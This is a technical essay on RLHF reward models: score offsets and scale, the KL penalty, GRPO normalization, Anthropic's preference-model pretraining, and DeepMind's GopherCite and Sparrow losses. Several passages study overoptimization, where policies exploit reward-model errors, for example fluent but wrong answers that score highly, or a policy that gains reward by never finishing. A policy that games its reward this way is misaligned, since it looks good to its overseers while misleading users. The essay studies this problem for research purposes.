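At the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, a one-point gap in reward multiplies the odds by e^20, or about 485 million. Halving all scores would reduce the gap to half a point and the factor to e^10, or about 22,000.

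| Gap in reward | Predicted preference for A | Change in the odds at β = 0.05 | Change in the odds at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | × 7.4 | × 148 |
| 0.5 | 62% | × 22,000 | × 72 billion |
| 1 | 73% | × 485 million | × 5 × 10²¹ |

With β = 1, the factor for a one-point gap would be e, about 2.7, which is the odds of a 73% preference. In theory, the values OpenAI used turn modest human preferences into near certainties. But PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. InstructGPT's policy sampled 256,000, so it would almost never have produced an answer that started out a hundred million times less likely than the usual ones. Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with the formula on a task where they knew the true reward. After 2 million samples, the policies were still well short of the best achievable reward, though longer training closed most of the gap.

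The scale of the scores matters when developers reuse a value of β. Huang and colleagues used 0.05 for every model size, although the standard deviation of the scores was 40% larger for their 6.9B reward models than for the 2.8B ones. Relative to the spread of the scores, the penalty was therefore 40% heavier for the 2.8B models. A wider spread isn't necessarily a fault, because a more accurate reward model can justify larger gaps between scores. But the 2.8B reward models were more accurate than the 1B ones (66.9% against 62.8%) and had a narrower spread, so at least some of the variation in scale was arbitrary.

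Developers can also correct for the reward scale during reinforcement learning by controlling the KL divergence directly, which leaves less need to rescale the rewards. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL divergence and changed β by up to 2% at each step to stay near it. If the rewards doubled, β could double too within about 35 steps. Nakano and colleagues stopped each WebGPT run at a point chosen partly from its KL divergence, between about 7 and 12, and found that this partly replaced tuning β.

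### When a constant is not harmless

The cancellation holds for the best policy and for a constant added once to every answer. Real training can break either condition.

The value function is one place where the zero point matters. In the 2019 code, the value head's weights all started at zero, so it predicted a reward of 0 everywhere. If rewards averaged 5, every answer would at first look much better than expected. Subtracting the batch's average advantage only partly fixes this. With λ at the usual 0.95, an unexpected reward of 5 gives the last token of a 24-token answer an advantage of 5 and the first token only about 1.5. The average is about 2.95, so after subtraction the last token has an advantage of about 2 and the first about −1.4. PPO would then make early tokens less likely and late tokens more likely, regardless of the answer's quality. Starting with a mean reward of zero prevents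 this.

Setting the zero point had less potential benefit in InstructGPT, because the value function started as a copy of the reward model. If the copy included the shifted constant, the shift changed every prediction and the final reward by the same amount. PPO computes advantages from differences between these numbers, so the shift cancels out from the first training step.

Fixed penalties are a more serious problem. Ziegler and colleagues wanted continuations to end at a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens, and gave any continuation without one a reward of −1 in place of its score. They did the same for summaries without a line break in the right place. Because rewards were normalized to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the penalty was one standard deviation below average. If the reward model's scores had averaged −5, a reward of −1 would have been excellent, and the policy would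 have learned to leave out the required full stop or line break.

Huang and colleagues gave a score of −1 to summaries with no end-of-text token, which have no valid score, and they suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did too. Adding c to the scores of finished answers while keeping the penalty at −1 multiplies the best policy's odds of finishing by e^(c/β). At a β of 0.05, adding one point multiplies those odds by about 485 million.

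In one of their examples, a 6.9B reward model scored several summaries of the same Reddit post. The supervised model's summary scored −3.42, the human-written reference −1.66 and the PPO policy's summary 2.87. A policy training against this reward model would have received a higher reward on this post by never finishing, and taking the penalty, than by writing either of the first two summaries. The trained policies still learned to end their summaries, probably because they had learned to write better ones that scored well above the penalty.

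Adding a constant to every token's reward can also cause problems, because longer answers receive it more times. This may explain why Huang and colleagues also found that reward whitening led to shorter summaries, which a language-model judge preferred less often. Reward whitening is an optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch and is meant to leave their mean unchanged.

The whitening code that Huang and colleagues print subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and adds the mean back. Suppose every answer has 30 tokens and a score of 3 at the end, with zeros elsewhere, ignoring the KL penalty. The mean per token is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.54. Whitening turns the final 3 into about 5.5 and each zero into about −0.09, so ten extra tokens lower the total reward by almost 0.9. Huang and colleagues did not test whether this small penalty per token was the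 cause.

Finally, a fixed zero point makes training curves easier to read. Labelers preferred a supervised summarizer to the human references 43% of the time, and they preferred Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3B policy to the references 61% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale with references at zero, those rates correspond to scores of roughly −0.3 and 0.4. A developer can see about when the policy should overtake the demonstrations by looking at where the curve crosses zero, although overoptimization can raise the curve without improving the answers.

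### A separate offset for every prompt

InstructGPT's shift sets one constant for all prompts, but the pairwise loss also leaves a separate offset C(x) undetermined for each prompt x, as in the earlier example of cooking and legal prompts. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) describes reward models that differ only in these offsets as equivalent.

A single bias can only remove the average of these offsets. Suppose half the demonstrations answer cooking prompts, with an offset of 5, and half answer legal prompts, with an offset of 0. Setting the overall mean to zero leaves the cooking answers at 2.5 on average and the legal answers at −2.5, so a mediocre recipe would still score higher than an excellent legal answer.

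The offset doesn't change the best policy, because Z is a separate sum for each prompt and the offset cancels there too. It doesn't affect best-of-n sampling either, since that only compares answers to the same prompt. But it still causes practical problems. A fixed reward of −1 for unfinished answers would be a severe penalty on a recipe and a bonus on a legal answer. The value function has to learn each prompt's offset before it can separate a good answer from a prompt with a high offset. Average reward can also rise or fall because a batch contains more of one kind of prompt.

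Offsets can also distort rescaling. If scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and the offsets have a standard deviation of 2, the overall standard deviation is √5, or about 2.2. Dividing by it shrinks every meaningful gap by a factor of 2.2 because of offsets that carry no information. The 2019 normalization had this weakness because it measured the spread over all prompts together.

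Absolute labels would remove the ambiguity in the reward score's zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on judgments of single texts, such as whether a summary is factual, has no arbitrary offset. The 1-to-7 ratings from InstructGPT's labelers could have anchored the scores for each prompt, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings.

### Penalties that center the scores

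Eisenstein and colleagues needed comparable scores because they were combining five reward models into an ensemble. Suppose three models give answers A and B scores of (1, 0), (6, 5) and (−4, −3). Two score A higher. The minimum score is −4 for A and −3 for B, so an ensemble that uses the minimum chooses B. The third model determines the result only because it has the lowest offset for this prompt. With the median, the first model would determine the result because its offset is in the middle.

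Their solution was to add a small penalty to the loss during training:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l) + η (r_w + r_l)²

The formula in the paper gives the penalty the opposite sign, which would push the scores away from zero, but the text makes clear that the penalty is meant to pull them toward zero. If the two scores are C + g/2 and C − g/2, where C is the offset and g is the gap, their sum is 2C. The penalty is then 4ηC², which doesn't depend on the gap. For a prompt with only two answers, the penalty can therefore set the midpoint to zero without interfering with the preference.

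With more answers per prompt, the two terms conflict. Three scores can't add up to zero in every pair unless all three are zero. For a ranking of K answers, the squared sums over all pairs add up to

(K − 2) × (sum of the squared scores) + (sum of the scores)²

The first part pulls all the scores toward zero, which narrows the gaps between them, while the second part centers the scores. The first part would have been substantial for InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine answers, which is a reason to keep η small.

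A small coefficient can be enough because the pairwise loss does not counteract the centering. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 0.001. If both scores in a pair are around 5, the penalty pulls each down with a gradient of 0.02, compared with 0.27 from a correctly predicted preference at a gap of 1. Over many pairs, the preference gradients push scores both up and down, while the penalty always pulls an offset toward zero. Open-source training libraries later offered centering as an option.

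The developers of InternLM2, a 2024 open-weight language model, instead kept scores between −5 and 5 by adding a penalty that rises steeply near either limit. This limits how much the scale and offsets can vary between reward models, so developers have less need to retune PPO for each one. Offsets can still differ between prompts within that range.

### Rewards that level off

An offset matters most when a developer applies a nonlinear function to the score. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that raw Bradley–Terry scores put too much value on improving answers that are already good. If one answer beats a reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, their scores differ by 2.3. Even with β = 1, the best policy then multiplies the odds of producing the second answer rather than the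 first by 10. If the reference was already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and a learned reward model may not detect it reliably.

They replace the score with

u = log σ( r − r_ref(x) )

where r_ref(x) is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The new reward is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference. In the example, the factor falls from 10 to 1.01. At Stiennon and colleagues' β of 0.05, it would fall from about 10²⁰ to 1.2.

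Far below the reference, the transformed reward rises almost as fast as the raw score, but above the reference it levels off. Raising the raw score from 3 points below the reference to the reference itself adds 2.36 to the transformed reward, while raising it another 3 points adds only 0.64. Training therefore concentrates on weak answers and gains little from raising scores that are already high, where the reward model's errors are most likely to distort training.

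The zero point is now a design decision because it sets the level at which an answer counts as good enough. InstructGPT's single bias would not be adequate. On a prompt with an offset of 5, an improvement from 5 to 6 would add only 0.004 to the transformed reward, so the policy would learn almost nothing from that prompt. On a prompt with an offset of −5, an equal improvement from −5 to −4 would add 0.99.

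Wang and colleagues therefore set a reference for each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the supervised model and used them to estimate the 85th percentile of its scores. They trained PaLM 2 policies with PPO against small reward models (220 million parameters each). Policies trained on the transformed rewards had higher win rates at the same KL divergence, as judged by a larger reward model and by a prompted language model.

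The transformation also makes adding two rewards more sensible. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same total. The balanced answer has a higher total after the transformation, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, and its product is 1.8 times as large. This assumes that judgments of the two qualities are independent for a given answer.

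### GRPO and normalization within a prompt

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024. It removes each prompt's offset without any change to the reward model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

with both statistics taken over that group of answers. The group mean does the job of PPO's value function. The table applies this to the four scores from the earlier ranking example, then doubles the scores and adds 5.

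| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Doubled reward plus 5 | Minus its mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.375 | 1.27 | 9 | 2.75 | 1.27 |
| B | 1 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.12 | 6 | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| D | −1 | −1.625 | −1.50 | 3 | −3.25 | −1.50 |

GRPO's advantages stay the same when a constant is added to every reward in a group, because the group's mean rises by the same amount and GRPO subtracts the mean. They also stay the same when every reward is multiplied by a positive number, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows or shrinks by the same factor. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. InstructGPT's shift would therefore make no difference under GRPO, unless the group included an answer with a fixed penalty. GRPO also applies its KL penalty outside the reward, so doubling the scores no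 longer has the effect of halving β.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the rewards barely differ. Suppose a program marks eight answers to a mathematics problem as right (1) or wrong (0). If four are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles every advantage. If seven are right, it is 0.33 and the division triples them. Very easy and very hard problems therefore count for more than they otherwise would. To avoid this, a 2025 variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide.

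The problem can be worse with a learned reward model. If four answers score 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would prefer the best to the worst only 50.7% of the time. After division by the standard deviation, their advantages run from −1.34 to 1.34. That range is nearly as wide as the one in the table, where the best answer was predicted to be preferred to the worst 95% of the time. The policy would then learn from score differences that are probably noise.

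The case for keeping the division is also stronger with a learned reward model. A program that returns 0 or 1 has a fixed scale, so Dr. GRPO loses little by omitting the division. A reward model's scale can vary with its size, data and training length, and without the division, larger scores again mean larger updates relative to the KL penalty. One compromise is to subtract each prompt's mean and then divide by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. This removes the offsets and the overall scale, but a prompt whose answers all score nearly the same still has little influence.

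## Anthropic's preference models, 2021–2022

Anthropic also trained its assistants with RLHF, but almost every step of its process differed from OpenAI's. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) developed methods for training reward models, which Anthropic calls preference models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) then used them to train assistants with PPO.

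| | InstructGPT | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per judgment | Four to nine, ranked | Two, one chosen |
| Reward model size | 6B | Seven sizes from 13M to 52B |
| Largest policy | 175B | 52B |
| Extra training before the human comparisons | Nine public language datasets | About 8 million public preference pairs |
| Policy's preparation for PPO | Imitating demonstrations | Imitating a prompted model |
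| Zero point of the score | Demonstrations average zero | None set |
| KL penalty weight β | 0.02 | 0.001 |

### One pair of answers per turn

Anthropic's crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model. At each turn the model gave two answers, the worker chose the more helpful one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful answer. Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally. This left about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

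This method yields fewer comparisons per answer read than ranking nine answers. But each answer is scored in only one pair, so shuffling the data does not cause the repetition that OpenAI blamed for overfitting. Some text still repeats, because the chosen answer becomes part of the prompt at later turns. Bai and colleagues trained for one epoch at every stage to limit overfitting.

The labels were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor compared with OpenAI's projects. Anthropic had selected workers for the quality of their writing rather than for how often they agreed with researchers or each other, and hoped that varied data would make up for lighter checking.

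Anthropic used context distillation instead of an SFT stage to produce its policies' starting weights. It wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. A language model behaves much more like an assistant when this prompt precedes its input. Askell and colleagues recorded the prompted model's next-token probabilities on other text, then trained a model to reproduce them without the prompt. The preference models started from plain pretrained language models.

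Bai and colleagues name size as another contrast with InstructGPT, writing that OpenAI "did not train preference models larger than 6B parameters". OpenAI had in fact tried 175B reward models and rejected them, partly because their training was less stable. For the helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues summarized the benefit of size in a formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

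P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the model's size adds about 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the data adds about 1. Going from 6 to 52 billion parameters would add 1.5 points. This gain is close to the slow improvement with size in WebGPT and well below what Stiennon and colleagues found for summaries. When Anthropic trained on those summary comparisons, accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, so no simple formula fit.

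### A token that marks the end

Anthropic's preference models use the same kind of head and pairwise loss as OpenAI's. The head takes the hidden state at the last token as input, and Anthropic added a special end-of-context token to every text so that the last token was always the same. Askell and colleagues found that this improved accuracy with or without preference pretraining.

They suggest two reasons why the end marker helps. First, a few extra words can reverse a statement, as when "I would recommend this hotel" continues with "to nobody", so it helps to know that the text is complete. Second, the network only has to produce a sensible score at the marker, rather than at every point where the text might end. The end-of-text token in OpenAI's summarization pipeline served the same purpose.

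### Preference model pretraining

Because human comparisons are expensive to collect, Anthropic added a stage between language-model pretraining and training on human feedback. In this stage, called preference model pretraining (PMP), the model learns from plentiful public internet data in which users have already shown which of two texts they think is better.

| Source | Training pairs | Which text counts as better |
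|---|---|---|
| StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 5.8 million | The answer with more upvotes, plus a bonus if the asker accepted it |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more upvotes |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The section after an editor reversed suspected vandalism |

Askell and colleagues trained on this data for one epoch, at a tenth of the learning rate used for language-model pretraining. They then trained on the smaller target dataset at a hundredth of the pretraining rate.

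They did not use the public pairs in their original form. If answer A had more upvotes than answer B, they replaced the pair with two new ones:

- "GOOD: A" should score above "BAD: A"
- "BAD: B" should score above "GOOD: B"

The loss on the first new pair is −log σ(r(GOOD: A) − r(BAD: A)), which compares two labels for the same text rather than comparing A with B. The model therefore learns which features go with a good answer, but the loss does not train it to rank the answers themselves in any particular order.

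Askell and colleagues call this binarization. It improved accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5 points with 500 pairs of target data and by about 2 points with 5,000. The result surprised some of the team, because a preference model is meant to produce a ranking. Their explanation is that StackExchange users and Anthropic's labelers rank texts differently, so a model that has firmly learned the StackExchange ranking has to unlearn part of it.

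*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested the effect of binarization by fine-tuning models to predict a random ranking of 676 two-letter symbols. Some models were first pretrained on versions of the ranking scrambled by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. The more scrambled the pretraining ranking was, the more data a model needed to learn the true one, and heavy scrambling was worse than no pretraining. Another model was pretrained on binary labels, which showed only whether each symbol belonged to the top or bottom half of the true ranking. It did about as well as a model pretrained on a moderately scrambled ranking. Binarization therefore makes pretraining less helpful when the pretraining and fine-tuning rankings are similar, but protects against harm when they conflict.

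A second adjustment mattered just as much. During PMP, Askell and colleagues added ordinary next-token training on the better text in each pair:

loss = preference loss + language-modeling loss on the better text

The preference loss alone helped when target data was very scarce, but with more data the model ended up worse than one without preference model pretraining (PMP). The language-modeling loss alone made almost no difference, and only the combination of the two helped consistently. Askell and colleagues suspect that the preference loss alone teaches shortcuts, such as judging by length or by how often certain words appear, and that predicting the text forces the model to keep richer features.

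Anthropic measured the benefit on seven tasks: OpenAI's summary comparisons, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a scene, and five ethics datasets.

| Target data | Models below about 1B parameters | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| 500 pairs | No apparent benefit | Clear improvement |
| 5,000 pairs | Little evidence of benefit | Smaller improvement |

PMP is therefore most useful for a large model with little human data. Bai and colleagues trained most of their preference models on about 140,000 comparisons, 28 times the larger amount in the table. PMP probably contributed less to their assistants than these experiments suggest.

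### Checking one preference model with another

The best test for overoptimization is to have people compare the policy's answers at several points in training, but that is slow and expensive. Bai and colleagues used a cheaper test, similar to a held-out test set. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate preference model on each. They then trained the policy against one, the train model, and used the other, the test model, only to score the policy's answers. If the policy exploits an error that only the train model makes, the train score rises but the test score does not.

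Anthropic ran two sets of experiments, each with seven policies from 13M to 52B parameters. In one set, every policy trained against a 52B preference model, while in the other, each policy trained against a preference model of its own size. Test preference models of all seven sizes then scored every policy, which gave 49 evaluations per set.

The train and test scores rose together at first. In the main example, they stayed close for about 150,000 training samples, then diverged, with the train score higher. Policies trained against smaller preference models eventually scored poorly on the 52B test model. Larger test models also distinguished more sharply between strong and weak policies. Bai and colleagues concluded that larger preference models are more robust.

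The design isolates the preference model's size fairly well, because each small policy was trained once against a 52B model and once against a small one. Two features may still exaggerate the advantage of size. The judge was a 52B model, so it probably shared more biases with the 52B train model than with the small ones. Almost all the comparisons also involved answers from 52B language models, so small policies wrote text unlike the preference models' training data, and several of those runs became unstable. The test also misses any error common to both halves of the data. If crowdworkers in both halves rewarded confident mistakes, the two scores would rise together while the answers got worse.

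The result also does not directly contradict OpenAI's choice of a 6B reward model. Anthropic's preference models were always at least as large as the policies they trained, so the experiments did not test pairing a policy with a much smaller reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

In these runs, the reward also rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy for much of training, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. Bai and colleagues suggest this is because a small change δ in the policy changes its reward in proportion to δ but increases its KL divergence in proportion to δ².

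### Calibration, and its limits at high scores

Anthropic used the preference model's score as the reward without shifting or rescaling it. Bai and colleagues say there is "no good reason" for this choice except that earlier work had made it, and suggest it might be better to penalize bad answers more heavily. Because the scores had no fixed zero point, they subtracted each preference model's average score on a held-out dataset before comparing the models.

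Because Anthropic did not rescale the scores, the gaps between them should still predict how often people choose the higher-scoring answer. Bai and colleagues checked this by grouping held-out comparisons by score gap and measuring how often the preference model was right in each group. The accuracy of models trained only on helpfulness data matched the predictions very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident: they were right somewhat more often than their scores implied.

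The preference models were well calibrated on answers like those in the training data. When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because two excellent answers tend to have similar scores and are hard to tell apart. But the training data also contained few excellent answers. PPO pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, so the scores become less reliable as training succeeds.

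Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare versions of the assistant from different points in training. They converted the results to Elo ratings, on which a one-point difference in preference score equals about 174 Elo points. The preference model had predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers' comparisons showed.

Much of the discrepancy arose because, in training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, while in the crowdworkers' conversations the assistants under test had written the earlier replies too. When the preference model scored these real conversations, its predictions moved considerably closer to the human results but still differed from them. Using only the preference model's choice in each pair, and ignoring how far apart the scores were, made no significant difference, so exaggerated scores alone did not explain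 the remaining errors.

Anthropic's researchers wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. In the first, they professed ignorance and suggested a Google search. The second was a fluent explanation that put the number of electors at 270, when there are 538. The preference models strongly favored the second, the kind of error a policy could exploit. They had been trained only on text from language models, which may be why they failed so badly on these answers. Crowdworkers also rarely checked facts, so their comparisons did little to train the models to penalize such mistakes.

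Anthropic responded by collecting more comparisons between high-quality answers. For about five weeks, crowdworkers compared answers from its latest assistants. Roughly once a week, Anthropic added the new comparisons to the old ones and retrained both the preference models and the policies. Even with the new data, the final preference model was less accurate when the answers were better. It was right on 74% of comparisons from the original models, 70% of those from models that used best-of-n sampling, and 67% of those from the RLHF assistants.

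The new comparisons still helped. Bai and colleagues trained two 52B assistants with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each, one using only the original data and the other using equal parts of all three kinds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mix.

### Preference pretraining after Anthropic

Alibaba adopted preference model pretraining for its first Qwen chat models in 2023. It first trained the reward model on a large set of comparisons, then on higher-quality human judgments of Qwen's own answers. The second stage raised accuracy on Alibaba's main helpfulness test from 62.7% to 74.8%, but lowered it on Anthropic's from 76.5% to 74.0%. In the first stage, the reward model evidently learned preferences that carried over to other companies' data, and the second stage adapted it to Alibaba's own. These figures don't show how well a reward model would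 have done without the first stage.

Two years later, Wang, Lin and colleagues (*WorldPM*, 2025) tested this directly. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, using the ordinary pairwise loss instead of good and bad labels. They chose StackExchange after comparing it with Reddit and Quora, using 800,000 pairs from each site. A 7B model trained on the StackExchange pairs scored 84.4 on RewardBench, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Training on StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3.

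With more pretraining data, models of every size got better at spotting deliberately flawed answers. The 72B model also improved steadily at recognizing correct answers in mathematics, code and science, while the 1.5B model did not. No model improved on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style, because the models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while some of the human and AI judges who supplied the test labels still favored longer answers.

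Their training curves also support Askell and colleagues' suspicion about shortcuts. Very early on, the model was right 82% of the time when users had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy rose slowly when the shorter answer was preferred and stayed about the same when the longer one was, so a model trained on enough pairs can apparently learn to rely less on length.

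Wang and colleagues next fine-tuned 72B reward models on three preference datasets, with and without the pretraining stage. The table shows the style-adjusted change in accuracy from pretraining, in percentage points.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +8.6 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| Mathematics | +7.2 | +5.4 | +3.7 |
| General knowledge | +4.8 | +2.7 | +0.3 |
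| Human preferences in chat | +1.9 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| Safety | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The benefit of pretraining shrinks as the fine-tuning data grows, as it did in Anthropic's experiments, but it can still carry over to the policy. When Wang and colleagues used two 72B reward models to train the same 32B policy with GRPO, the one with pretraining raised the score on Alibaba's internal writing test from 73.5 to 78.1 and on its coding test from 56.6 to 64.5. The gains on public benchmarks were smaller.

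*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept the pretraining stage but dropped the human votes. Its method, POLAR, trains a reward model to read a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and to score the candidate higher if it came from the same language model as the reference. Generating this data takes only computing. Askell and colleagues had tried something similar in 2021, when they replaced the worse Reddit comment in each pair with text from a language model and found that this sometimes transferred better.

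The idea follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Under this formula, a reward can be read as how much more likely the target policy is than the starting policy to write an answer. After pretraining, Dou and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model on human rankings. During PPO, the reward model compares each of the policy's answers with a good reference answer.

An ordinary reward model lacks that reference, so Dou and colleagues separated its effect from that of pretraining. They trained one 8B policy against several reward models and averaged its scores on 20 benchmarks. Before this training, the policy's average was 56.5.

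| Reward model | With 1.8B parameters | With 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no reference answer | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With reference answer, no pretraining | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| With reference answer and pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

At both sizes, pretraining accounts for more of the improvement than the reference answer does. The 7B version also beat a WorldPM reward model ten times its size, which brought the same policy to 60.5 but had no reference answers to compare with. Reward models without POLAR's pretraining were competitive at predicting human preferences and fell behind only when used for PPO, so testing accuracy alone would have missed much of the benefit.

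Preference pretraining has nonetheless remained uncommon. Wang and colleagues describe Anthropic's work as one of the few attempts to use forum votes at scale. One likely reason is that developers can now initialize a reward model from a finished assistant, which gives much of the same benefit without extra training. Large public preference datasets have further reduced the need for a separate pretraining stage.

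WorldPM's pretraining helped most with mathematics and code, where developers can increasingly check answers with programs instead of a reward model. It helped less with open-ended chat, where developers still need one. Wang and colleagues expect better annotation to improve reward models' subjective judgments more than additional pretraining data would.

Two papers from 2026 propose other ways to use cheap feedback to address the shortage of good comparisons that led Anthropic to preference pretraining. *WildReward* trains reward models on ordinary users' conversations with assistants, without annotated pairs. Its models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, outperformed some reward models with 70 billion. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* keeps the pairwise loss but weights the training examples, because preference data from different sources varies in quality.

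## DeepMind's reward models for GopherCite and Sparrow

In 2022 DeepMind built two assistants that backed their answers with evidence from Google Search. GopherCite (March) answered single questions and quoted a web page word for word. Sparrow (September) held conversations, searched only when a reply needed evidence, and had 23 rules to follow. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepMind trained the reward models for both on comparisons, but it also trained them on judgments of single answers. For Sparrow, it fitted several 70-billion-parameter networks into memory by having them share most of their layers.

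### GopherCite's small reward model

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues fine-tuned Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, to write an answer followed by a supporting quotation. Their reward model was a separate 7-billion-parameter network from the same family, with a linear head on pretrained weights. The generator was 40 times the size of the reward model, compared with 29 times in InstructGPT. The reward model received the question, the answer and the quotation but not the rest of the web page, so it had the same information as the human raters.

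The training data contained 33,242 pairs of answers. Raters compared 27,425 of them, and the researchers generated the other 5,817 automatically from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In some of the generated pairs, both answers were the same, but one came with its real evidence and the other with random sentences. Unlike Anthropic, DeepMind selected raters for agreement with its researchers. To supply training data, raters had to match the researchers' judgments at least 85% of the time, and 24 of the first 100 candidates passed.

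InstructGPT's developers dropped tied pairs. Menick and colleagues kept them and set the target to an even split:

loss = −½ log σ(g) − ½ log σ(−g)

Here g is the gap between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when g is 0. It rises to 0.81 when g is 1 and to 1.55 when g is 3, so training on a tie pulls the two scores together.

Raters also judged each answer on its own, marking whether it was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation was enough to show that it was true. A second output of the reward model predicted whether an answer met both criteria, and training minimized the average of this prediction's loss and the preference loss. If both answers have useless quotations, the extra label records that both failed, which a comparison would not show because it records only which one the rater disliked less.

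### Choosing among answers and declining to answer

The reward model helped most with best-of-n sampling, which DeepMind calls reranking. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. Natural Questions contains short factual questions, and ELI5 contains requests for explanations posted to a Reddit forum.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
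| Supervised model, first answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for ELI5) | 74.8 | 66.9 |

These tests used only 115 and 121 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points. The 30-point gain from reranking on Natural Questions is far too large to be due to chance, but the 5-point difference between the two best-of-64 results might be. Some of the gain may also come from better sources, because the 64 candidates drew on different search results and picking an answer meant picking a web page too.

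As in WebGPT, reinforcement learning helped less when the answers were also reranked. Menick and colleagues suggest that it made the sampled answers less varied, leaving fewer distinct answers for reranking to choose from. They also trained on four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions, which is consistent with the better result on ELI5.

GopherCite used the same scores to decide when to decline a question, returning "I don't know" if the best candidate scored below a fixed threshold. When the threshold was set so that the system attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were plausible and supported. The reward score worked better for this purpose than the probability the generator assigned to its answer.

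This success is a little surprising because a single threshold requires scores to be comparable across questions, but the pairwise loss leaves each question's offset undetermined. Large arbitrary offsets would have made the system decline to answer based on the question's topic instead of the answer's quality. One likely reason this didn't happen is that the network scores answers to every question using the same features, such as whether the quotation matches the claim, and the extra loss trained those features on absolute judgments. However, the extra loss had its own output, so it did not directly constrain the reward's zero point.

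High scores also did not guarantee true answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A reward model that learns whether a quotation supports an answer is unlikely to penalize such a response.

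### Sparrow's softmax and its off-topic distractor

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built Sparrow from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several replies, most often four. Glaese and colleagues returned to the softmax loss that Ziegler and colleagues had used for best-of-four choices, with one addition. They paired the chosen reply with each rejected one and added a distractor, a random reply from another conversation:

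loss = −log( e^(r_b) / (e^(r_b) + e^(r_o) + e^(r_d)) )

r_b, r_o and r_d are the scores of the best reply, the other reply and the distractor. A four-way choice produces three such triples, each containing the best reply.

Replies sampled for the same conversation are nearly all on topic, so comparing them teaches a reward model little about relevance. The model could predict many choices from style alone. The distractor prevents this because it may be a well-written reply to something else.

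Suppose the best reply scores 1 and the other scores 0.5. If the distractor also scores 0.5, the loss is 0.79, and training pushes the distractor's score down with a strength of 0.27, its share of the predicted probability. Once the distractor scores −2, the loss is 0.50 and the strength is only 0.03. The distractor therefore has a large effect on training at first, but very little once the reward model has learned to recognize irrelevant replies.

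### A zero point built into the loss

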